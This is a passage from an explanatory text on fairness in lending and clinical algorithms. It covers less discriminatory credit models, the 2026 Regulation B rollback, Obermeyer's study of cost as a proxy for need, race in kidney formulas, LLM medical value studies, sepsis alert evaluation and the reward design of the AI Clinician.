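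### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A developer can include fairness in the objective and train the model to minimize

prediction error + w × disparity,

where the disparity might be the gap in approval rates and w is its weight. The training data need an estimate of each past borrower's group, but the finished model scores new applicants without it. The table shows three invented models and their totals under different weights.

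| Model | Prediction error | Approval gap (points) | Total, w = 0 | Total, w = 0.1 | Total, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 | 12 | **10.0** | 11.2 | 16.0 |
| B | 10.1 | 8 | 10.1 | **10.9** | 14.1 |
| C | 11.5 | 3 | 11.5 | 11.8 | **13.0** |

If the developer puts no weight on disparity, the result is model A. A small weight gives model B, which reduces the disparity by a third with very little extra error, and a large weight gives model C.

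Another method, which doesn't need a weight, is to train many models on the same data, varying the inputs or the random starting point. This often produces several models that are about equally accurate but make different mistakes, and developers can pick the one with the smallest disparity. Black, Raghavan and Barocas discuss this in *Model Multiplicity* (2022). If equally accurate models treat groups differently, a lender can hardly use accuracy to justify choosing the more unequal one. The chosen model may have done well on the test data by chance, however, so the developer needs to check it on new cases.

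The harder question is how much accuracy a lender must give up. A strict reading of "as well" in the old commentary would rule out any alternative that is less accurate. A looser reading would ignore small losses of accuracy, but even these can be expensive. On 100,000 loans, replacing 0.1% of the borrowers who repay with borrowers who default costs $500,000 at the figures used above. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), conclude that no purely quantitative definition will work and that the law has to rely on a standard of reasonableness.

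Upstart, an online lender, tried to settle the question with an outside monitor. In 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, submitted made-up loan applications that differed only in the applicant's college. A graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid roughly $3,500 more over five years than a graduate of New York University. Upstart then agreed with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, examine its model. The firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024.

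Relman Colfax, the monitor, found that Upstart approved Black applicants at significantly lower rates than white applicants. It did not find that the model's variables were close proxies for race, so removing one suspicious variable would not have fixed the disparity. It did find alternative models with smaller disparities and slightly lower accuracy. It was willing to treat a model as comparable if its accuracy fell within the statistical uncertainty of the original model's accuracy. Upstart did not accept that the alternatives met its business needs, and the monitoring ended without agreement.

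Under the monitor's standard, a lender with little data would have to tolerate a larger drop in accuracy than a lender with a lot, because uncertainty shrinks as the test sample grows. Stating the loss in dollars for each additional good borrower approved would avoid this problem, but somebody would still have to decide how large a loss is too large.

### The 2026 change to Regulation B

On April 22, 2026, the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B. The change took effect on July 21. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (CFPB, 2026) reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

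The bureau argues mainly from the wording of the act. In a 2015 housing case, *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court held that an anti-discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions and that reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act, for example, forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The credit act only forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" a protected trait, and the bureau reads that phrase as referring to the lender's reasons. The Federal Reserve relied on congressional committee reports when it wrote the original regulation, but the bureau considers those reports too weak to outweigh the text.

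Opponents answered that a 1976 Senate report expressly allowed courts to consider the effects of a lender's practices. They also pointed out that the act makes punitive damages depend partly on how intentional a violation was, which would make little sense if every violation were intentional. The bureau replied that intent comes in degrees, including reckless disregard for the law.

*Inclusive Communities* also covered a section of the Fair Housing Act on real-estate lending, which is harder for the bureau to explain because that section's wording is close to the credit act's and doesn't mention effects. The bureau argues that the rest of the Fair Housing Act showed that Congress had disparate impact in mind, and that the credit act contains no such signs. That distinction is plausible, but the Court gave little explanation for this part of its ruling, so it could be read either way. By the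 bureau's count, two federal appeals courts had found that the credit act covers disparate impact and two had assumed so without deciding, but the bureau considers their reasoning thin.

The bureau also had policy reasons for the new rule. It worries that lenders who fear liability will balance their results by race, which may be unconstitutional, or avoid new methods that would widen access to credit. It expects lenders to experiment more with automated underwriting under the rule. Opponents consider disparate impact especially important for automated models because intent is so hard to prove. They are right about this in the imaginary city, where nobody intended to exclude the second group, but the model learned a pattern from the addresses its developers supplied.

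The bureau acknowledges that some consumers may be more likely to be refused credit or to pay more, but says it lacks the data to estimate how many. GAO, Congress's auditor, notes that the bureau could not quantify the expected savings for lenders either. The bureau's upper estimate for a lender's one-time adjustment costs is between $5,600 and $9,600.

The same rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes, which some lenders had set up for groups with poor access to loans. NCLC, a consumer advocacy group, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that this change practically eliminates such programmes. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit.

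### What still applies

Disparate treatment remains illegal, as does using neutral criteria that a lender designs or applies as proxies with the intention of favouring or harming a protected group. A lender that used addresses in order to exclude a protected group would still break federal law, but on the bureau's reading, a lender whose model produced the same refusals without that intent would not.

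The Fair Housing Act separately protects mortgage applicants. The change does not affect that act, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains from the industry's side. In January, the federal housing department (HUD, 2026) proposed withdrawing its own regulations on disparate impact under the act. In August, it reopened the comment period and proposed similar changes to its rules for recipients of federal funding. Removing the regulations would leave the details to the courts, but the department can't overturn the Supreme Court's decision that the act covers disparate impact. Car loans, credit cards and student loans generally fall outside the act, so applicants for these lose the most protection.

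They may still have state law, which Massachusetts used against Earnest. Fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on September 17, 2026 confirming that they will keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). California's legislature has passed a bill to strengthen the state's enforcement (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*). A lender that operates nationwide may therefore find it simplest to keep testing its models everywhere.

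The bureau cites these other laws to argue that consumers will lose little. One consumer advocate objected that this argument conflicts with the savings the bureau promises lenders, because a lender that must still test for disparate impact would save little. The bureau answered that lenders would still gain in some ways, such as through cheaper examinations, but conceded that some lenders may change nothing.

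Opponents have filed at least two lawsuits. On May 27, 2026, two nonprofits, the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and Rise Economy, sued in Washington, DC, together with BLDS and SolasAI, two firms that advise lenders on fair lending. NFHA's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) asks the court to set the rule aside, arguing that the bureau exceeded its authority and did not follow required procedures. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), the plaintiffs also challenge the appointment of the bureau's acting director, a challenge that could defeat the rule without any decision on disparate impact.

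The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the other suit in Massachusetts on October 29. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) sets out their argument that discrimination persists, sometimes in new forms in AI-based financial products. The announcement cites higher mortgage refusal rates for applicants of colour, even after accounting for credit score and income.

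The plaintiffs in Washington did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case is pending, so lenders are working under the new version. The court has scheduled written arguments through January 12, 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the losing side to appeal and the case to reach the Supreme Court eventually. It thinks the conservative majority there may well agree with the bureau.

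## What clinical tools predict, and what the prediction stands in for

Lenders eventually learn whether a borrower repaid, but hospitals have no record of how much care a patient needed or how much a treatment would have helped. Developers therefore train clinical tools to predict something that staff did record, usually a bill, a diagnosis code or a doctor's past decision. These records depend on what the health system did as well as on the patient's condition. An insurer gets a bill only if the patient received care, a diabetes code appears only if someone tested the patient's blood, and a record of surgery exists only if a surgeon agreed to operate. A model trained on such records learns to predict a combination of illness and access to care. The sepsis label that counts only patients whom clinicians tested and treated has the same weakness.

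### Spending as a proxy for need

Many US health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who would benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, October 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these tools. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified the tool as Impact Pro, which the health-services company Optum sells.

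The tool uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. It does not use race. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically marked a patient for the programme. For scores between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the patient's doctor decided.

This design relies on the hospital's assumption that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and on the developer's assumption that need shows up as spending. Obermeyer's team tested the second assumption on the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses is itself a proxy, since people who rarely see a doctor may have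 unrecorded illnesses. But laboratory results and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients had worse diabetes, anaemia, kidney disease and blood pressure than white patients with the same score.

The team then simulated a fairer selection. Whenever a white patient just above the cut-off was healthier than a Black patient just below it, they swapped the two, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

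### Accurate about spending, wrong about need

The score predicted spending almost equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care in the following year cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover doesn't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, mistrust of doctors, and doctors' own biases.

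A correct forecast of cost can misjudge need. Suppose, using invented figures, that each chronic condition costs $2,000 a year to treat in patients with good access to care and $1,500 in patients with poor access, and that the programme accepts anyone who will cost at least $6,000 a year. A perfect model would admit patients with good access once they had three conditions, but patients with poor access would need four. Improving the model can't fix this, because the fault lies in the goal of predicting cost.

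*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the same case and argues that when a model predicts a biased proxy, adding an input can make it better at predicting the proxy and worse at predicting the real outcome. Distance from a hospital might be such an input. People who live far away may spend less on care because they go less often, so including distance would improve the forecast of spending but lower the scores of remote patients who are just as ill as those who live nearby.

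### Changing the target

Obermeyer's team also trained three new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted. For each model, the table shows how much of the hospital's spending and illness the highest-scoring 3% of patients accounted for, and what share of those patients were Black.

| Trained to predict | Share of all spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
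|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | **16.5%** | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | **21.5%** | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | **14.8%** | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting its own target, and the choice of target nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. Avoidable spending was a better target than total spending even for a hospital that cared only about saving money, because these programmes save money mainly by preventing medical crises, while they increase spending on primary care and help at home. It would also have selected more Black patients.

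Doctors' judgement did little to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had drawn patients at random from each band of scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

The researchers took their results to the developer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the inputs and the training method but replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This was a test on past data, so it doesn't show how many more Black patients later received help.

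That October, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, the developer's parent company, telling it to show that the tool did not discriminate or to stop using it. The company replied that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do," the Star Tribune reported. This was true, but the problem was that the model had been designed to predict cost.

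Obermeyer's team offered other organisations free help removing bias from their algorithms, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, propose a measure for detecting a bad target before deployment, based on how quickly a model improves as it receives more data about each group.

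### Knee pain: asking the patient

A doctor's past judgement can be as misleading a training target as a medical bill. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays on a scale that the British researchers Kellgren and Lawrence published in 1957. In the United States, Black patients report more pain than white patients with the same grade. Either the extra pain comes from something outside the knee, such as stress, or the grade misses some of the damage. A model trained to reproduce radiologists' grades could not show which explanation is right, because it would learn to overlook any damage the grades leave out.

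*An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network trained on knee X-rays to predict the pain that patients reported. Radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the gap in pain between Black and white patients, and the network's predictions accounted for 43%. Because the network received only the images, this suggests that a good part of the unexplained pain came from the knee. The network explained less of the gap when the team trained it on a less diverse group of patients.

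Reported pain is also an imperfect target, because it varies with mood and expectations. More than half of the gap remained unexplained. Surgeons use the severity of arthritis to help decide who gets a new knee, so a better measure of severity might give more Black patients access to surgery. A trial is needed to show whether those patients would then have less pain.

### Race in the kidney formula

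Kidney specialists had a sound target but disputed the use of race to estimate it. The standard measure of kidney function is the glomerular filtration rate, the volume of fluid the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly requires infusing a chemical and tracking how fast the body clears it, so doctors usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. In the American studies behind the formulas, Black participants had more creatinine on average than others with the same measured function, so the developers added a race term. This term raised the estimate for Black patients by 21.2% in one common formula and 15.9% in another, according to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*.

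The adjustment mattered most near a threshold. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that American patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their estimate falls to about 20. With the 15.9% adjustment, a Black patient whose unadjusted estimate was 18 received an estimate of 20.9 and could not start to build up waiting time until the unadjusted figure fell to about 17.3.

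The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force in 2020. In 2021, it recommended that all US laboratories switch to a new formula, refitted to the data without race. Poff (2025) reports in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* that the national transplant network, OPTN, banned the race-adjusted formulas for its purposes on July 27, 2022. From January 5, 2023, OPTN gave hospitals a year to search their waiting lists for Black patients whom the old formulas had delayed, and to apply to have the lost time restored. Hospitals must still check each new candidate.

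The network restored waiting time to 21,119 patients, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026). The median gain was 1.7 years, a large change when the average wait is three to five years (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In a study of 181,314 candidates, the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black patients and no significant change among other patients. The study compared rates before and after the policy, so other factors may have contributed, but a nationwide trend would probably have affected the other patients too.

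Restoring waiting time required old laboratory results, which many patients didn't have. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 109 of 274 eligible Black patients at one transplant centre got time back. Staff could not find the necessary records for another 104. People with poor access to care have fewer old test results, so the remedy probably missed some of the patients the health system had served worst. OPTN has since tightened the rules. Under its *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025), hospitals must have a written procedure for finding the evidence and must tell patients the outcome, starting in September 2025.

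### Should clinical formulas use race?

The case for removing race begins with the fact that it is a social classification, which hospitals record inconsistently and which is a poor guide to one person's muscle mass or diet. A race term applies a group's average difference to every member, including people of mixed ancestry, whom someone has to assign to a single category. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* adds that such adjustments have left Black patients undiagnosed, and reports that in 2023 an expert panel of the American Thoracic Society rejected the use of race in interpreting lung tests.

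The main argument on the other side is accuracy. When Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021) introduced the new kidney formula in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, they compared several estimates with directly measured kidney function. The table gives the median error in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size. A plus sign means the formula overestimated kidney function.

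| Formula | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Older formula, with race | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| Older formula, race term deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 |
| New formula, fitted without race | −3.6 | +3.9 |

Deleting the race term without refitting the formula nearly doubled the size of the error for the patients the deletion was supposed to help. Refitting the formula without the term left their error about as large as it had been with the race term, but in the opposite direction, and made the estimates worse for everyone else.

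The direction of the error matters because overestimates and underestimates do different kinds of harm. Overestimating kidney function delays referral and a place on the transplant list. Underestimating it can lead a doctor to reduce or withhold a drug that the kidneys could have cleared safely, or to turn away a healthy would-be kidney donor. The change was therefore an improvement for patients approaching kidney failure, even though the error did not shrink, but it may not have been an improvement for Black cancer patients whose chemotherapy dose depends on the estimate.

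*Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* (Williams, 2023) makes the strongest case for the old formula. Williams argues that it led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and other patients with the same measured kidney function, which is what equal treatment should mean. He also cites a projection that the new formula will remove the diagnosis of kidney disease from 5.51 million adults who aren't Black. He overstates the old formula's fairness, since it overestimated kidney function more in Black patients than in others. But losing the diagnosis would harm any of those 5.51 million adults who would have benefited from early treatment.

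The federation of European laboratories, by contrast, still supports the older formula, without separate values for Black patients, according to *CYSTATIN C*. The figures from American patients suggest that this approach underestimates Black patients' kidney function, but those figures may not apply in Europe.

Measuring cystatin C, another substance in the blood, could make much of the argument unnecessary because it tracks kidney function without depending on race. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a meta-analysis, found that formulas combining cystatin C with creatinine had the same average bias in Black and other participants, although the figure for Black participants was uncertain. The cystatin C test costs more, and many laboratories don't offer it.

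In other cases, including race makes up for poor data, and removing it more clearly hurts the group with the poor data. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*, studied colorectal cancer in 77,836 American adults. Family history predicted cancer less well for Black participants, probably because their recorded history was less reliable. A model without race underestimated their risk. Adding race improved the predictions for Black participants and put more of them in the high-risk group, which could give them better access to screening.

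A general ban on race in clinical formulas would therefore help some patients and harm others. A useful comparison of a formula with and without race covers the errors each version makes in each group and what those errors lead doctors to do.

### The values in language models' advice

Some hospitals now use large language models to support clinical decisions. The values in a model's advice come from its training text and from people's ratings of its answers, so there is no target like "next year's spending" for an outsider to inspect. Researchers have to infer the values from the model's choices.

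For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 cases with two medically reasonable options each, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging them. They gave each case to 12 language models ten times each, and to 25 American doctors once. In 24 of the cases, neither option got more than 70% of the doctors' votes. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and it was no less consistent where doctors were divided.

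The team then used logistic regression to estimate how much weight each model gave to four principles of medical ethics: respecting the patient's wishes, doing good, avoiding harm and being fair. As a group, the doctors gave 43.7% of the weight to the patient's wishes. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, gave it 6.1% to 12.8%. The other eight were within the range of individual doctors.

The exact weights depend on which principles each option is judged to serve. When other doctors relabelled the cases, the top principle stayed the same for only six of the 12 models. The finding about which models differed most from doctors held up better, though developers have since released newer versions that may behave differently. Whatever the exact weights, the consistency matters in practice because a hospital that relies on one model gives every patient the same view, whereas patients at a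 hospital with 50 doctors can ask for a second opinion.

Patients can also state their preferences, and Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested whether this changes a model's advice. The study added statements about matters such as risk, cost and quality of life to a cancer case and a cardiology case. Before any preference was stated, GPT-5.2 rated its own recommendations at 3.5 on a 1-to-5 scale of aggressiveness, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2. All four models tested acknowledged the patient's preferences every time, but their ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. Gemini's ratings moved in the expected direction for five of the eight kinds of statement, and DeepSeek-R1's did so for all eight. Statements about risk and quality of life had the largest effects, while those about cost had no statistically significant effect.

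The study was a pilot with two cases, and the models scored their own advice. A small shift in the recommendation may also be correct when one treatment is clearly better. Still, a doctor who reads that the model has considered the patient's wishes can't assume that they affected the recommendation. Instructing GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before answering didn't make it more responsive to them.

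Other studies examine omission bias, people's tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from failing to act. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that this bias was stronger in language models than in people. Most models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. *OMIT the Action* (2026) therefore counted a model as biased only if it favoured inaction under two wordings of the same dilemma. All eight models it tested showed the bias, to very different degrees.

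These were general moral dilemmas, so they don't establish how the models would treat patients. If the bias carries over, a model that gives double weight to harm from acting would raise a 50% treatment threshold to 67% under the threshold rule. Patients with risks between 50% and 67% would go untreated.

### The US rule on discriminatory tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A rule that the US health department published in the Federal Register (2024) applies this to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, automated or not, including printed kidney formulas and language models. Since May 2025, hospitals and other covered organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their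 tools use a protected trait as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

A search based on inputs would find the old kidney formula. Impact Pro used age and sex, so a hospital would have to list it too, but its inputs would not show that using spending as a proxy disadvantaged Black patients. The search would miss a tool that used none of the listed traits as inputs, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply. People may dispute whether that ban covers unintended unequal effects, as they do with disparate impact in lending.

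On October 22, 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down several of the rule's provisions insofar as they expanded sex discrimination to include gender identity. The ruling did not affect the section on decision-support tools, and in June 2026 the health department confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that the rest of the rule remains in force.

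## Setting alarm thresholds and treatment goals in clinical tools

Even when a clinical tool predicts the right thing, someone has to decide how high a patient's risk must be before the tool interrupts a nurse. The threshold rule from the first section gives that level for a single patient, but a hospital deciding whether to turn on an alert also needs to know whether the alarms do more good than harm across all its patients.

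### Net benefit

**Net benefit** puts true and false alarms on one scale:

net benefit = true alarms per patient − false alarms per patient × p/(1 − p),

where p is the threshold probability. By the threshold rule, a false alarm costs p/(1 − p) times as much as a missed case, so each true alarm adds 1 and each false alarm subtracts that fraction. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces the measure to Peirce, the American philosopher, and credits Vickers with plotting it over a range of thresholds, since nobody can measure the true costs exactly.

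At a threshold of 10%, each needless check has a weight of 1/9, so nine of them offset the benefit of finding one sepsis case. If a check takes ten minutes, the hospital has decided that finding one case is worth up to an hour and a half of a nurse's time spent on patients without sepsis. At 5%, the weight is 1/19 and the limit is a little over three hours. The nurse who answers the alarms may disagree with either limit.

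The net benefit formula gives every false alarm the same weight. On a ward, the tenth false alarm of a shift probably does more harm than the first, because by then it takes the nurse away from someone who needs her. Too many false alarms also lead to **alert fatigue**, in which staff stop paying attention to alerts, including the correct ones. Net benefit doesn't capture this unless the analyst counts only the alarms that somebody acts on.

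*Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* explains that a model is worth using only if it does better than two policies that need no model. One is to intervene for everybody, which for a sepsis alert means checking every patient. The other is to intervene for nobody, which always has a net benefit of zero.

### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

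In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model. They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019 and compared the model's scores with the patients' outcomes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%).

According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the team counted an alert whenever the score reached 6, a cut-off within Epic's recommended range. The model produced alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 sepsis cases. It caught the other 843 (33%), and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The table shows the net benefit per 1,000 stays, calculated from these counts.

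| Policy | True alarms | False alarms | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert at a score of 6 | 21.9 | 159.4 | 13.5 | **4.2** |
| Alert on everyone | 66.4 | 933.6 | **17.2** | −37.4 |
| Alert on no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 10%, using the model does better than checking every patient or checking none, though only by the equivalent of about four sepsis cases found per 1,000 stays. At 5%, checking every patient does better than using the model, because 5.4% of the patients without an alert had sepsis, and anyone who thinks a 5% risk deserves a check would want those patients checked too. With this cut-off, the alert is useful only to a hospital whose threshold lies between 5.4% and 12.1%, the sepsis risks in patients without and with an alert.

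A hospital with a 5% threshold could choose a cut-off lower than 6, so the results in the table partly reflect the cut-off used. But no cut-off can make up for how weakly the model ranks patients. The Michigan team found that it gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low cut-off, which suits a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients, and that a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. It said each health system has to balance missed cases against false alarms for each type of user. Epic was right that the cut-off should depend on who answers the alarm. A higher cut-off would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have caught less than the 33% of cases caught by the low one.

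The company also argued that the model's purpose is to find patients whom clinicians might otherwise miss, and that it would probably have found 183 of them at Michigan. These patients, who had sepsis and an alert but had not received antibiotics in time, make up one in 38 of those flagged. If an alert about a patient already under treatment counts as a false alarm, since it takes up time and adds nothing, the net benefit is positive only at thresholds below 2.6%. The alert therefore looks worse when judged by Epic's stated purpose than it does in the table.

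Part of the dispute concerned what counts as sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, objected that Epic had relied on billing codes, which are used differently across hospitals, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. This is the proxy problem described in the previous section. The first version of the model also used antibiotics as an input, so its score could reflect a doctor's existing suspicion of infection. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a comment from October 2026, reports that the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

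Some evidence supports the model. After one hospital introduced it, mortality fell from 24.3% to 15.9% among patients who scored at least 5 and had not yet received suitable antibiotics. Other things may have changed at the hospital at the same time, and the benefit depends on staff responding to alerts. The same comment reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. If Michigan's nurses had responded to a random 13% of theirs, the number of cases caught would have fallen from 843 to about 110, which is 4% of all sepsis cases in the hospital.

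### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022, using a different kind of model that each hospital can adjust with data from its own past patients. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on 227,091 hospital visits and stays at four health systems. The new version ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the health system, compared with 65% to 84% for the original. At cut-offs that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis, roughly double the original's share.

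The model again did worst at Michigan, but the figures from there now give a net benefit of about 16 per 1,000 at a threshold of 5% and 6.5 at 10%. Alerting on everyone would give a negative net benefit at both thresholds. These numbers aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because the newer study used a different definition of sepsis and included patients who only visited the emergency department. The new model also gave useful warning, with correct alerts typically coming between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis.

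The alarm burden looks much heavier when alerts are counted by score rather than by patient. With a new score every 15 minutes, one patient can cross the cut-off dozens of times. At a cut-off of 25, Tuttle and colleagues found that 14.5% of the patients flagged went on to develop sepsis. Of all the scores above the cut-off, only about 4% were correct, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. A nurse's experience is closer to the 14.5% figure if the software mutes repeat alerts for the same patient, and closer to the 4% figure if it doesn't. In a simulation, muting each patient's alerts for eight hours greatly reduced their number but didn't make them more accurate.

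More than 100 healthcare organizations were still using the original version in August 2025. The validation of the new version did not measure whether using it saved lives.

### TREWS and the evidence on deaths

The evidence on this question is stronger for the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. The hospitals' developers worked with nurses and intensive-care doctors to fit it into their routines. At one hospital, TREWS replaced a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient had two general signs of inflammation and one of organ trouble, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*.

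The main study followed more than 590,000 patient encounters at several hospitals. Among patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the alert within three hours than when they did not, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*.

This was a cohort study, so nobody assigned patients to a fast or slow response at random. Suppose that 10% of patients with typical symptoms die and 25% of those with puzzling ones, however quickly anyone answers the alert. If patients with typical symptoms account for 70% of the alerts answered promptly and 50% of the rest, the death rates are 14.5% and 17.5%, but the prompt response caused none of that three-point difference. The researchers adjusted for the severity of illness in the records, but they couldn't adjust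 for everything a doctor sees at the bedside. TREWS monitored all these patients, so the comparison measures the value of responding quickly to an alert and doesn't directly show how many patients would have died without the system.

Other studies support the same conclusion but do not settle it. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where an alert was in use. But *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies of machine-learning alerts examined the alerts' effects in real care. In one of the three, a randomized trial in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% in the other group. Fast treatment probably helps, but it is itself a proxy for survival.

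### Giving a treatment system a goal

An alert leaves the choice of treatment to the clinician. In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues at Imperial College London and MIT published the AI Clinician, an experimental system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive-care patients with sepsis. *Artificial intelligence in health care* explains that doctors still disagree about the right balance between fluids and vasopressors.

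The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, the method described earlier for cars, but it learned only from past records, without experimenting on patients. The team divided each record into four-hour periods and assigned the patient's condition in each period to one of 750 states, based on measurements such as blood pressure and laboratory results. They also divided fluid and vasopressor doses into five levels each, giving 25 combinations. From the records, they estimated how likely a patient in each state was to move to every other state after each combination of doses.

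The goal was a single number at the end of each record: a reward of 100 if the patient survived and a penalty of 100 if the patient died. The program works backwards from these endings. A state that usually leads to survival gets a high value, a state that leads to that one gets a fairly high value, and so on. In each state, the system recommends the doses with the highest expected value. Leaving aside a small discount for later outcomes, a treatment that gives a probability of survival s has the value

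100 × s − 100 × (1 − s) = 200s − 100.

If a system scores survival as 100 and death as −100, a treatment with an 80% survival rate has a value of 60, and one with an 80.1% rate has a value of 60.2. The system will choose the treatment that saves one more patient in 1,000 even if it leaves many of the survivors dependent on dialysis. Too much fluid can fill the lungs, and vasopressors can cut off the blood supply to fingers and toes, but these harms count only if they make death more likely. The patient's wishes do not count at all. Changing the reward and penalty to 1 and −1 would make no difference, because the system would still rank treatments only by survival.

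When a tool accounts for a second harm besides death, its designers must decide how bad each harm is relative to the other. Suppose they score death at −100, survival without dialysis at 100 and survival with dialysis at 80. The system then treats an 80% chance of surviving with dialysis as equal to a 72% chance of surviving without it, because both have an expected score of 44. Some patients would accept that trade and others would find it appalling, but the designers have to choose one figure or let each patient set their own.

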